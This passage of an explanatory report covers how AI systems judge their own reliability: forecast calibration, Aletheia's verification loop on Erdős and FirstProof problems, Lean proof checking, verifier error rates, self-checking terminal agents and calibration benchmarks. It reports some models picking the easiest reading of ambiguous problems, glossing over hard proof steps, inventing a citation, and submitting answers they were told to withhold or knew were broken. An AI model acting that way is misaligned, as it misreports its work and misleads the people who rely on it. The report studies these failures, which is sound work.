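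WebATLAS succeeded on 63.0% of 165 web tasks, compared with 53.9% for the best earlier system. The agent it was built on succeeded on 47.9%. Adding a summarised record of the explored pages raised the success rate to 57.4%, and adding a planner and look-ahead search raised it to 63.0%. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a version without the uncertainty weights, so it is unknown how much the weights contributed.

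### Which studies tested the confidence of the forecasts

A simulator can help an agent succeed without giving reliable probabilities, so success rates don't measure calibration. Of these five projects, only the one by Ni and colleagues compared stated probabilities with outcomes, and it did so only for Polymarket.

| Study | What it measured | Calibration of imagined outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
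| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Similarity to real outputs, share of correct predictions, success of agents | Not measured |
| Ni and colleagues | Accuracy, success of plans, gains from choosing among plans | Measured for Polymarket prices, not for Diplomacy |
| Qian and colleagues | Simulator calls and task success | Not measured |
| Kumar and colleagues | Reward earned within a limited number of actions | Not measured |
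| Cheng and colleagues | Task success | Not measured |

In the Polymarket test, each model gave a probability that a share's price would be unchanged after five minutes, an hour and a day. The input included every trader's orders. The fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B's average probability matched how often the price stayed the same at all three horizons. The prompted GPT-6 models gave probabilities that were too high, and the gap grew with the horizon. In a separate test over 24 hours, GPT-6-Luna forecast no change in 45% of cases, but the price stayed the same in only 4%.

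Ni and colleagues also scored the forecasts of the size of the price change, with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is a proper scoring rule that extends the Brier score to quantities:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the change is at most $x$, and $y$ is the real change. The integral adds up the Brier penalties for every possible cut-off $x$. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says "no change" scores 0.37 cents. Given all the orders, the fine-tuned models scored 0.29, GPT-6-Luna 0.42 and GPT-6-Sol 0.55. GPT-6-Sol scored worse than GPT-6-Luna even though it correctly predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same more often (55% against 43%). Given only the agent's own orders, the fine-tuned models scored 0.31 and 0.32, still better than "no change", while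 both GPT-6 models still scored worse than "no change".

The match at the three horizons is weaker evidence than a full calibration test. It compares averages, so a model that gave every market the same probability could pass. The comparison also used orders that no trader would have in advance. In Diplomacy, where the simulated plans did much worse in the engine, the models wrote out a board without a probability, so an agent had no stated confidence to check before committing to its orders.

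## Can a system find its limits by checking its own work?

A system whose predictions come without probabilities can still check its finished work. A coding agent can run its program, and a theorem prover can recheck each line of its proof. If no attempt passes, the system can abstain. This method doesn't depend on stated confidence, but it is only as reliable as the verifier, which is often the same model that did the work.

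### Propose, check, revise

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics, works this way. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe a loop between three parts, each of which calls a Gemini model many times:

1. The Generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose.
2. The Verifier looks for errors in it.
3. The Reviser corrects the errors and sends the new version back to the Verifier. If the flaw is critical, the Generator starts again from the problem, according to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*.
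4. The loop stops when the Verifier approves a solution or when it reaches a limit set in advance. In the second case Aletheia returns no solution.

Aletheia checks a finished solution separately from the reasoning that led to it. Feng and colleagues found that a model can then spot flaws it missed while writing the solution. They suggest that it may miss them at first because training rewards bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning lends false support to a wrong conclusion.

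Aletheia answered 29 of 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 98.3% on those 29. On DeepMind's own set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of its answers were right.

### 700 open problems and ten new ones

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025 the DeepMind team ran Aletheia on the 700 that the site then listed as open. It proposed 212 solutions and returned nothing usable for the other 488. Mathematicians could grade 200 of the 212:

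| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically right, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Right for the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

The 50 in the middle row are valid proofs, but of something other than the intended problem, and often of something trivial. Feng and colleagues report that when a problem was ambiguous, the model tended to pick the reading that was easiest to answer. Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions. Aletheia found five of these solutions in print, and the team later found the other four.

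Two months later Aletheia tried the FirstProof challenge, ten questions whose answers mathematicians had found in their own research but not yet published. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that Aletheia offered solutions to six problems and that a majority of the experts consulted accepted each one. Five of the seven experts accepted the solution to Problem 8. None of the seven found an error, but they disagreed about whether the sketchy steps needed more than minor revision. On the other four problems, Aletheia either reported finding no solution or ran out of time.

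The six-for-six result combines answers from two versions of the agent, which used different underlying models. Both versions answered the same six problems. Version A was right on four and version B on five. The team then chose a preferred solution for each problem, and it acknowledges using its own expertise to do so. If the two versions made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on a typical problem 94% of the time, but somebody still has to recognise which one. A user without that expertise who received only version A's answers would have had two bad proofs among six.

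The team had already passed every solution to a Gemini model instructed to act as a strict journal reviewer. The model rejected version B's proof of Problem 3, so the abstention on that problem came from this second filter. It also classified version A's proof of Problem 7 as fixable and revised it, but the revised proof still contained a critical flaw.

### When right attempts are rare

Suppose 5% of a system's attempts are right. Its verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts:

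| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 accepted attempts are right, or 32%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of attempts are right and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of right attempts and $b$ of wrong ones, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b}.$$

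If half of a system's attempts are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, then 90% of the accepted attempts are right. If only 5% of attempts are right, the verifier would have to accept about 1 wrong attempt in 190, instead of 1 in 10, to reach the same 90%. A developer who measures a verifier on a balanced test set can therefore greatly overestimate how many accepted attempts will be right on harder problems.

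A loop makes this harder because wrong attempts get several chances to pass. If every attempt at a problem is wrong because the problem is beyond the system, and the verifier independently accepts each attempt with probability 10%, at least one of ten attempts will pass 65% of the time. More attempts mean fewer abstentions, and on such problems every extra answer is wrong.

The Erdős run gives only a lower bound on Aletheia's rate, because nobody graded the attempts that the Verifier rejected. At most 637 of the 700 problems lacked a technically correct answer, and Aletheia gave a wrong answer on at least 137 of those. The loop as a whole therefore let through a wrong answer on at least 21% of the problems it failed to solve.

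### Why the two results differ so much

Luck alone does not explain the gap between Aletheia's accuracy on FirstProof and on the Erdős problems. At the 31.5% accuracy it had on the Erdős problems, it would get six out of six right about once in a thousand tries. But six answers are too few to estimate its true accuracy on FirstProof precisely. A system with 61% accuracy would still get six out of six 5% of the time, even without anyone picking the better of two solutions.

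The problems also differed in a way that affects the formula. Every FirstProof question had a proof of at most five pages, which its author had already found. Nobody knew whether the Erdős problems had short proofs or, in some cases, exactly what the question was. With the invented verifier above, raising the share of right attempts from 5% to 50% would alone raise accuracy from 32% to 90%.

The filter was probably stricter on FirstProof because of the extra reviewing step. A stricter filter alone would have lowered the answer rate, but the rate rose from 30% to 60%. The model also improved. Feng and colleagues describe the one used on the Erdős problems as substantially weaker than its January 2026 successor, and they had also improved the scaffolding. Because the problems, the filter and the model all changed, the two runs don't show how much each contributed.

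### Proof checkers

If $b$ is zero in the formula, every accepted answer is right, however rare right attempts are. A proof checker comes close to a $b$ of zero. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against basic logical rules. The kernel has had bugs, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

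This gives a simple rule for abstention, which is to return a proof only if the kernel accepts it. A system that follows the rule can retry as often as its budget allows, because extra attempts no longer let extra errors through. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that combines this rule with a loop like Aletheia's. One agent writes and checks a proof in ordinary prose, and a second translates it into Lean and fills the gaps. *LeanMarathon* (2026) translated one of Aletheia's own results, its solution to Erdős problem 1051, into 8,513 lines of Lean. By December 2026 a successor, Aletheia2, had worked with a second DeepMind system on a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a 1984 prediction in number theory. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) that the main theorems passed Lean's checks.

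Requiring a Lean translation lowers the answer rate, because the system withholds correct proofs that it can't translate. This happens most in fields whose basic definitions nobody has yet written in Lean.

A proof checker also checks only the statement it receives. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the formal statement matches the informal question. The Erdős results show how much a mismatch could matter. Suppose Aletheia had translated all 200 graded solutions into Lean, keeping its own reading of each problem. Lean would have rejected the 137 wrong ones and accepted the other 63, but only 13 of those 63 (21%) answered the question Erdős meant.

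Somebody therefore has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. *LeanMarathon* takes its target statements from a separate file. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library checked the work and, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified "both the statement and the proof".

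*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes agents that wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. Such a proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, so it leaves out any that nobody thought of, such as what happens when a stranger picks up an unlocked phone.

### Tests, including tests that models write

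Most tasks have no formal statement, so a system has to rely on tests. A test suite tries a limited number of cases, so a program can pass every test and fail on the next input. The code that runs the tests can also be faulty. While building the benchmark *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and discarded 45 because of defects in their checkers. In 35 of these, the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

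Yin and colleagues tested how well models write verifiers. For each of the 222 remaining tasks, a model received the instructions and wrote a program to judge other people's solutions. The researchers then ran the program on hidden valid and invalid solutions. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 19 models in their main comparison, wrote verifiers that accepted 67% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones. Every model did worse on valid solutions than on invalid ones.

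Much of that strictness was useless. For the models whose records Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from verifiers that rejected every solution. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's list of allowed operations left out a harmless query that looks up a customer's past disputes. Its verifier then rejected all nine valid solutions because they included the query. The model had tested the verifier on its own solution, which also left out the query. That test failed for a different reason, and the model submitted the verifier without ever seeing it accept a correct solution.

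If a verifier rejects every solution, a system that abstains whenever the verifier rejects its work would always abstain, even when its work is right. A developer can detect this by checking that the verifier accepts a solution known to be right, and then a second correct solution that works differently.

### A model as the judge

A model that judges its own work, or the work of a copy of itself, can make the same mistake in both roles, just as ensemble members trained on the same data can share mistakes. If a Generator cites a theorem that doesn't exist, a Verifier with the same weights may also rate the citation as plausible. Feng and colleagues give an example from Aletheia in which the model attributed a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain it. Access to a search engine had mostly stopped the model from inventing papers, but subtler errors like this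 one remained.

The style of machine-written proofs makes them harder to judge. For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 mathematicians refereed 39 solutions from four AI systems to ten new problems. They found that the systems tended to treat routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". A judge that checks only whether each line is correct will find many correct lines even when a proof glosses over its hardest step.

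One response is to make the judge check every step. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, collected 21 proofs that experts had judged, most of them connected with FirstProof. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. Sun's verifier writes out the justification for each step and accepts a proof only if every step passes. It caught all 10, but it failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. One of these relied on a convention that specialists take for granted and the model didn't know. Ten invalid proofs are also too few to measure a low error rate. A verifier that accepts 26% of wrong proofs would still catch all ten 5% of the time. Showing that a verifier accepts fewer than 1 in 190 would require it to reject nearly 570 wrong proofs without accepting any.

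*QED* (2026) describes another strict system, which keeps the prover and the verifier in separate conversations so that the verifier doesn't inherit the prover's reasoning. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. That 100% agreement is much better than the 32% in the example, but the system gave an answer on only 8% of attempts.

How a check is organised seems to matter as much as the model that does it. Liu describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. Three leading AI systems found nothing wrong with a number-theory manuscript in twelve rounds of review, but OSVerify found an error in it using an older model. OSVerify also found mistakes in each of 11 preprints written by an OpenAI model, which had missed them. These are selected successes from a group that builds such tools, so they don't give an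 error rate. They do show that work can contain mistakes even when a strong model finds none.

Checking its own work doesn't help a system abstain if it has to submit an answer. In the test by Abouzaid and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was instructed not to return an answer until it had a complete proof. None of the four systems made substantial progress on Problem 4, in geometry, yet all of them submitted a solution. One spent $951 on it, more than it spent on any other problem.

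### Terminal agents that check themselves

Luo, Wei and colleagues measured self-checking in agents that work through a command line (*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, September 2026). For example, an agent asked to write a script that waits for a database to start can run it, read the output and correct the script before declaring the task finished.

The study covered ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks, with three runs each. For every run, AI judges identified when the agent first had a complete solution and recorded what the agent then concluded from its own checks. Luo and colleagues replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests, so they could compare the agent's verdict on its first solution with the test results.

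| Measure | Average over ten agents |
| --- | --- |
| First solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.4% |
| Right solutions that passed the check | 90.3% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.7% |
| Solutions that passed the check and were right | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

The agents nearly always checked their work, and when a check found an error, there usually was one. Passing a check was much weaker evidence that a solution was right. The 51.5% pass rate is about what the formula predicts from the second and third rows if 31% of first solutions are right. In that case, passing raises the chance that a solution is right from 31% to just over half. Under the scoring rule from the start of this report, an agent that loses as much for an error as it gains for a right answer then does only slightly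 better by submitting than by abstaining. An agent that loses three times as much as it gains should abstain even after its solution has passed.

Of every 100 wrong first solutions, the agents on average missed the error in 39, repaired 30, and detected an error but failed to repair it in 31. In some of those 31 cases, the agent may have thought its repair had worked. In the rest, it had evidence that its work was broken, and reporting this would have been more useful than submitting the solution.

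The checks were still worth making, since accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first solution and the last. The official tests may also be imperfect. In their audit, Yin and colleagues found Terminal-Bench tests that counted skipped cases as passes. If the version that Luo and colleagues used has the same fault, some solutions they counted as right were wrong, and the agents' checks were even less reliable than they appear in the table.

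The formula makes it possible to compare the verifiers roughly, although their developers measured them on different tasks:

| Verifier | Accepts right work | Accepts wrong work | Accepted work that is right, if 5% of attempts are | The same, if 50% are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 90% | 10% | 32% | 90% |
| Terminal agent checking itself | 90% | 39% | 11% | 70% |
| Verifier program written by GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 5% | 40% | 93% |
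| Proof checker | Whatever the system can formalise | Almost none | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve the checking by training. In the usual method, distillation, a small model learns to imitate a stronger one's entire output. Its training examples therefore only show the strong model checking its own good solutions, which doesn't prepare the small model to check the bad ones it produces itself. In their method, the small model (the student) writes the first solution, and the strong model (the teacher) checks it, repairs it and checks it again. The student trains only on the teacher's part.

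With three Qwen3.5 models as students, the new method raised success rates on TerminalBench from 27% to 36%, 46% to 63%, and 38% to 50%. Ordinary distillation on the same tasks reached 28%, 55%, and 45%, and it lowered the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs outside the training tasks, by 6 to 26 points. The new method changed those scores by −2 to +4 points.

A little over half of the gain came from what the students did after the first solution, and the rest from better first solutions. Luo and colleagues kept only the examples in which the teacher ended with a right solution, so the students practised finding and repairing errors but never saw a case in which it was best to abstain and report that the task remained unsolved.

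### What an empty search establishes

A proof that passes a reliable checker settles the question, but a failure to find one shows much less. Suppose a system can solve a problem, but each attempt has only a 1% chance of producing the proof. Fifty attempts will then all fail 61% of the time. With a 10% chance per attempt, they would all fail only 0.5% of the time. Fifty failures therefore show that the problem is not easy for this system, but not whether a longer search would solve it.

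Feng and colleagues gave the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved to Gemini Deep Think, an agent that ran on the same underlying model and used about twice as much computation. It solved eight. The model could produce proofs for the other five, so the agent failed on them because of how it organised the search. Other AI systems have also solved some of the 700 problems since Aletheia's run, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. On FirstProof, Aletheia needed about ten times as much computation for Problem 7 as it had for earlier problems, and with a lower limit on computation the problem would have counted as an abstention.

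A failed attempt may also be close to a solution. A team from ETH Zurich looked into why all four systems in the second FirstProof test failed on three of the problems. Team member Johannes Schmitt told Nature that in some cases the systems were missing one more unexpected idea, which the human proof had used to close the last gap. When such a system abstains, it has found no proof within its budget, but its search can't show that the problem is beyond its abilities.

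A system can sometimes do better by searching for a disproof as well as a proof, because repeated failure to prove a claim doesn't show that it is false. Liu reports that in July 2026 Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomial maps, by finding an explicit counterexample in three dimensions. A proof checker confirmed the counterexample within a day.

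## How well calibrated are language models in 2026?

A proof checker can confirm a counterexample, but no program can check most of the answers people want from a language model, such as the year a court decided a case. Whether the model should answer such questions depends on how reliable its confidence is. To test this, evaluators either let the model decline questions and count its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, or ask for a probability with every answer and compare it with how often the answers are right. Scores on the main test that lets models decline rose steeply between 2025 and 2026. There is less evidence about stated probabilities, and much of it concerns models that newer ones have replaced.

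### A test that lets models decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and Jackson and colleagues tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The models answer from memory, without search or documents, and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

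Another AI model grades the responses. One question asks for the heating value of a fuel made from coal, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If a model gets $r$ of $n$ questions right and $w$ wrong, its three scores are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{r}{n}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{r-w}{n}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{n-r}.$$

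The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, which also include those it answered partly right or not at all. It is easily mistaken for the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The instructions don't include this threshold, so a model that answers only when it is 90% sure follows them but misses points it could have gained. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

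### Fewer errors, but a higher hallucination rate

The table shows five models' results per 100 questions on the original test. The 2026 figures come from a September report by Artificial Analysis (2026). The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, so about 31% of its responses were wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
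| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 | 73% |

Opus 4.1 had the best net score in 2025. Fable 5.1 got 31 more questions right than Opus 4.1 and 7 fewer wrong, but its hallucination rate was 24 points higher. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declining, out of all those it didn't get right. There were only 33 questions that Fable 5.1 didn't get right, compared with 64 for Opus 4.1, and it answered most of the 33 wrongly. Haiku 4.5 has the lowest hallucination rate in the table because it declined so often, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

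Which measure matters depends on the questions. On questions like those in the whole test, Fable 5.1 would give about 24 wrong answers per 100 and Opus 4.1 about 31. On obscure questions that neither model can get right, Fable 5.1 would give wrong answers about 73% of the time and Opus 4.1 about 49%. An agent that looks things up when its model declines also does better with a lower hallucination rate, because it won't look anything up when the model answers wrongly instead of declining.

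A rise in the hallucination rate can also mean that a model guesses more. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. The number of wrong answers must have risen too. It could have stayed level only if Opus 5 had answered more than about 80% of questions correctly, and Opus 5 was less accurate than Fable 5, which answered 65% correctly.

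### The scores at the start of November 2026

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with a 3,000-question version that drops the questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the leading models on each measure. In the table below, figures marked "about" or "at most" are calculated from the published ones.

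| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at most 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 46 | at most 48% | 2% to 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score was 46, so it gave 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. The 32 responses that were not fully right included these 22, so its hallucination rate was 22/32, or 69%. Of the answers it gave, between 22% and 24% were wrong, depending on how many of the other 10 responses were partly right.

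The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon are its net score and hallucination rate. If $r$ and $w$ are the percentages of questions it answered clearly right and clearly wrong, then $r - w = 54$ and $w = 0.11\,(100 - r)$, so $r \approx 58.6$ and $w \approx 4.6$. Carbon gave a clearly right or wrong answer to about 63% of the questions and was right on 93% of those. Fable 5.1 gave such an answer to 90% and was right on 76% of those.

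Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model. Since it is not among the top three on net score, it got at most 48 questions right, and it declined or was only partly right on at least half of the questions. The Tom's Hardware article *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate in its headline, but with Argon included, Carbon has neither the lowest hallucination rate nor the fewest wrong answers.

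Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $c$, the scores per 100 questions are:

| Error penalty $c$ | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 17 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice only when the penalty $c$ is below about 0.54, which is more likely in a brainstorming session than in a legal filing. This comparison assumes that each model would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. A user could tell Fable 5.1 that the penalty for errors is high, but Moon's tests of small open models give reason to doubt that a model would adjust its answers consistently.

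With 3,000 questions, each Claude model's net score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the gap between 48 and 46 could be due to the choice of questions. Carbon's lead is too large to explain that way. There is little sign that models have memorised the published questions, since net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

Claude's scores also include some answers from a different Claude model, because Anthropic's interface reroutes requests that its safety filters flag. When Artificial Analysis first tested Fable 5 in June 2026, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its tests, mostly on scientific questions.

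The results above predate Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released later in November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first on the Intelligence Index, the company's combined score for overall ability, but the index is a poor guide to abstention. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of declining it, its accuracy would rise by 1 point, which would add 0.10 to the index. Its hallucination rate would also rise, from 22/32 to 22/31, or by 2.2 points, which would subtract 0.11. Its index would therefore fall very slightly.

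### Why declining well is not the same as calibration

AA-Omniscience records whether a model answered but not how confident it was. Fable 5.1 gave 90 clear answers, of which 68 were right. If it had attached a probability of 76% to every answer, it would have been calibrated on average, while 99% would have made it overconfident by 23 points. Its net score would be 46 in both cases.

A calibrated model can also do badly on AA-Omniscience. For example, a model that answered all 100 questions with 20% confidence and got 20 right would have zero calibration error, but a net score of −60 and a hallucination rate of 100%. It should have declined to answer, but its stated confidence at least warned the user that each answer was probably wrong.

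A planner can apply its own threshold to a calibrated probability, requiring less confidence to move an empty cup than a full one. When a model only answers or declines, the threshold is already set, and the planner can't determine what it is.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), built by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, is a widely used source of data on models' stated confidence. It has 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Each model gives an answer and its confidence, and Scale AI computes the root-mean-square calibration error. When the exam first appeared, models got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 points. A model that is right 8% of the time has an error that large if it claims about 90% confidence on every question.

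The leaderboard of 7 August 2025 lists 33 results, with calibration errors from 34 to 89 points, 26 of them above 70. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, and all five results with errors below 70 points were among the eight most accurate. But the most accurate model, which got 25% of the questions right, had an error of 50 points, while the model with the lowest error, 34 points, got 20% right.

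These errors look worse than they would on ordinary questions because of how the organisers chose the exam. A question reached human review only if several leading models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, which is perfect calibration. On an exam made only of the 200 it missed, it would have 80% confidence and no right answers, an error of 80 points. The real filter used several models, so the effect on any one of them is less extreme, and it is weaker for later models whose mistakes differ. Still, an 80-point error on this exam doesn't mean a model is overconfident by 80 points in everyday use.

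Calibration error on the exam will also shrink as models learn more, whether or not they get better at judging how likely their answers are to be right. Fable 5.1 got 59% of the questions right in September 2026. A model with that accuracy would have an error of about 41 points if it always claimed complete certainty, lower than 31 of the 33 results on the 2025 leaderboard. Dividing each model's error by the error it would have if it were always certain gives a fairer comparison. The best-calibrated model of 2025 had an error of 34 points and would have had 80 if it were always certain, a ratio of 43%. A model with 59% accuracy would need an error of about 17 points to match this.

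More recent scores often don't include the model's confidence. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, and marks only whether each answer is correct. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the model answered 71.3% of the questions correctly. Neon's accuracy would be the same if it claimed certainty on every answer, but its calibration error would then be about 29 points.

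### ConfidenceBench

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, published a test made specifically for stated confidence. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, kept private so that models can't learn them in training. There are 50 in each of four groups:

- **Spatial reasoning.** For example, someone puts a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table, and the model has to say where the marble is.
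- **Precise mathematics.** These are calculations of several steps in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- **Word lookup.** An example is to name the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- **Unknowable facts.** One question asks for the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Each of 15 models answered every question three times and gave a probability for its answer. The metric is the Brier score, where lower is better. A model that guesses among four options and assigns each guess a 25% probability scores 0.1875.

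| Model or person | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. Flash-Lite also did much worse than a model that assigns 50% to every answer, which always scores 0.25. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and many of the high ones were for wrong answers on the spatial and word-lookup questions. It was one of the newest models in the test, so calibration does not improve with every release.

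ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank the "best-calibrated" models by Brier score, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Opus 4.6 tied for the best score although it was underconfident on all four groups of questions. One way to separate the two is to compare a model's score with what it would have scored by always stating its own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so a constant 82.7% would have scored 0.143 (lower is better). Its actual probabilities reduced this by about 28%. The volunteer was right on 70.5% of the questions, for which the constant would score 0.208, and the volunteer's probabilities cut that by half. On this measure, the volunteer was better than Gemini at telling right answers from wrong ones, despite answering fewer questions correctly. The accuracies reported for the volunteer's four groups average only 66%, but the conclusion is the same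 with either figure.

That comparison rests on a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The small differences between the leading models are also unreliable. If penalties on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 0.2, an average over 200 questions has a standard error of 0.014, which is more than the gap between first place and GPT-5 with standard reasoning. Comparing models on the same questions reduces this noise without removing it. The test gives little support to the claim that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, both because of this noise and because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate and tied for the best score.

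The 50 unknowable questions limit how good any score can be. If models can only guess the answers, the best possible Brier score on those questions is 0.1875, so a model that was perfect on the other 150 would still score 0.047 overall. The strongest models gave about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, which is right for a four-way guess, but they answered correctly much more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. If a model gives 25% confidence and is right 40% of the time, the mismatch adds only 0.0225 to its Brier score, the square of the 15-point gap.

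Models from OpenAI and the Gemini 2.5 family often refused the word-lookup questions, mostly because they would not reproduce copyrighted text. Because ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, a model that refused over copyright got the same score as one that didn't know the answer.

### Does longer reasoning help?

The three GPT-5 rows are for the same model with different limits on how much it reasons before answering. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort (0.121). Some of the difference could come from refusals, if their number changes with effort.

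The benefit of reasoning should depend on the kind of question. One of the mathematical questions is to take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round the result. The first root is 29.4449, so the digit is 4 and the answer is 85. A model that first rounds the root to 29.445 takes the digit to be 5 and gets 107. A model that works carefully can catch that mistake, and then has good reason to be more confident. But reasoning can't supply the colour of a kiosk that the model has never read about, just as a thousand more rollouts couldn't reveal a handle missing from the robot's world model.

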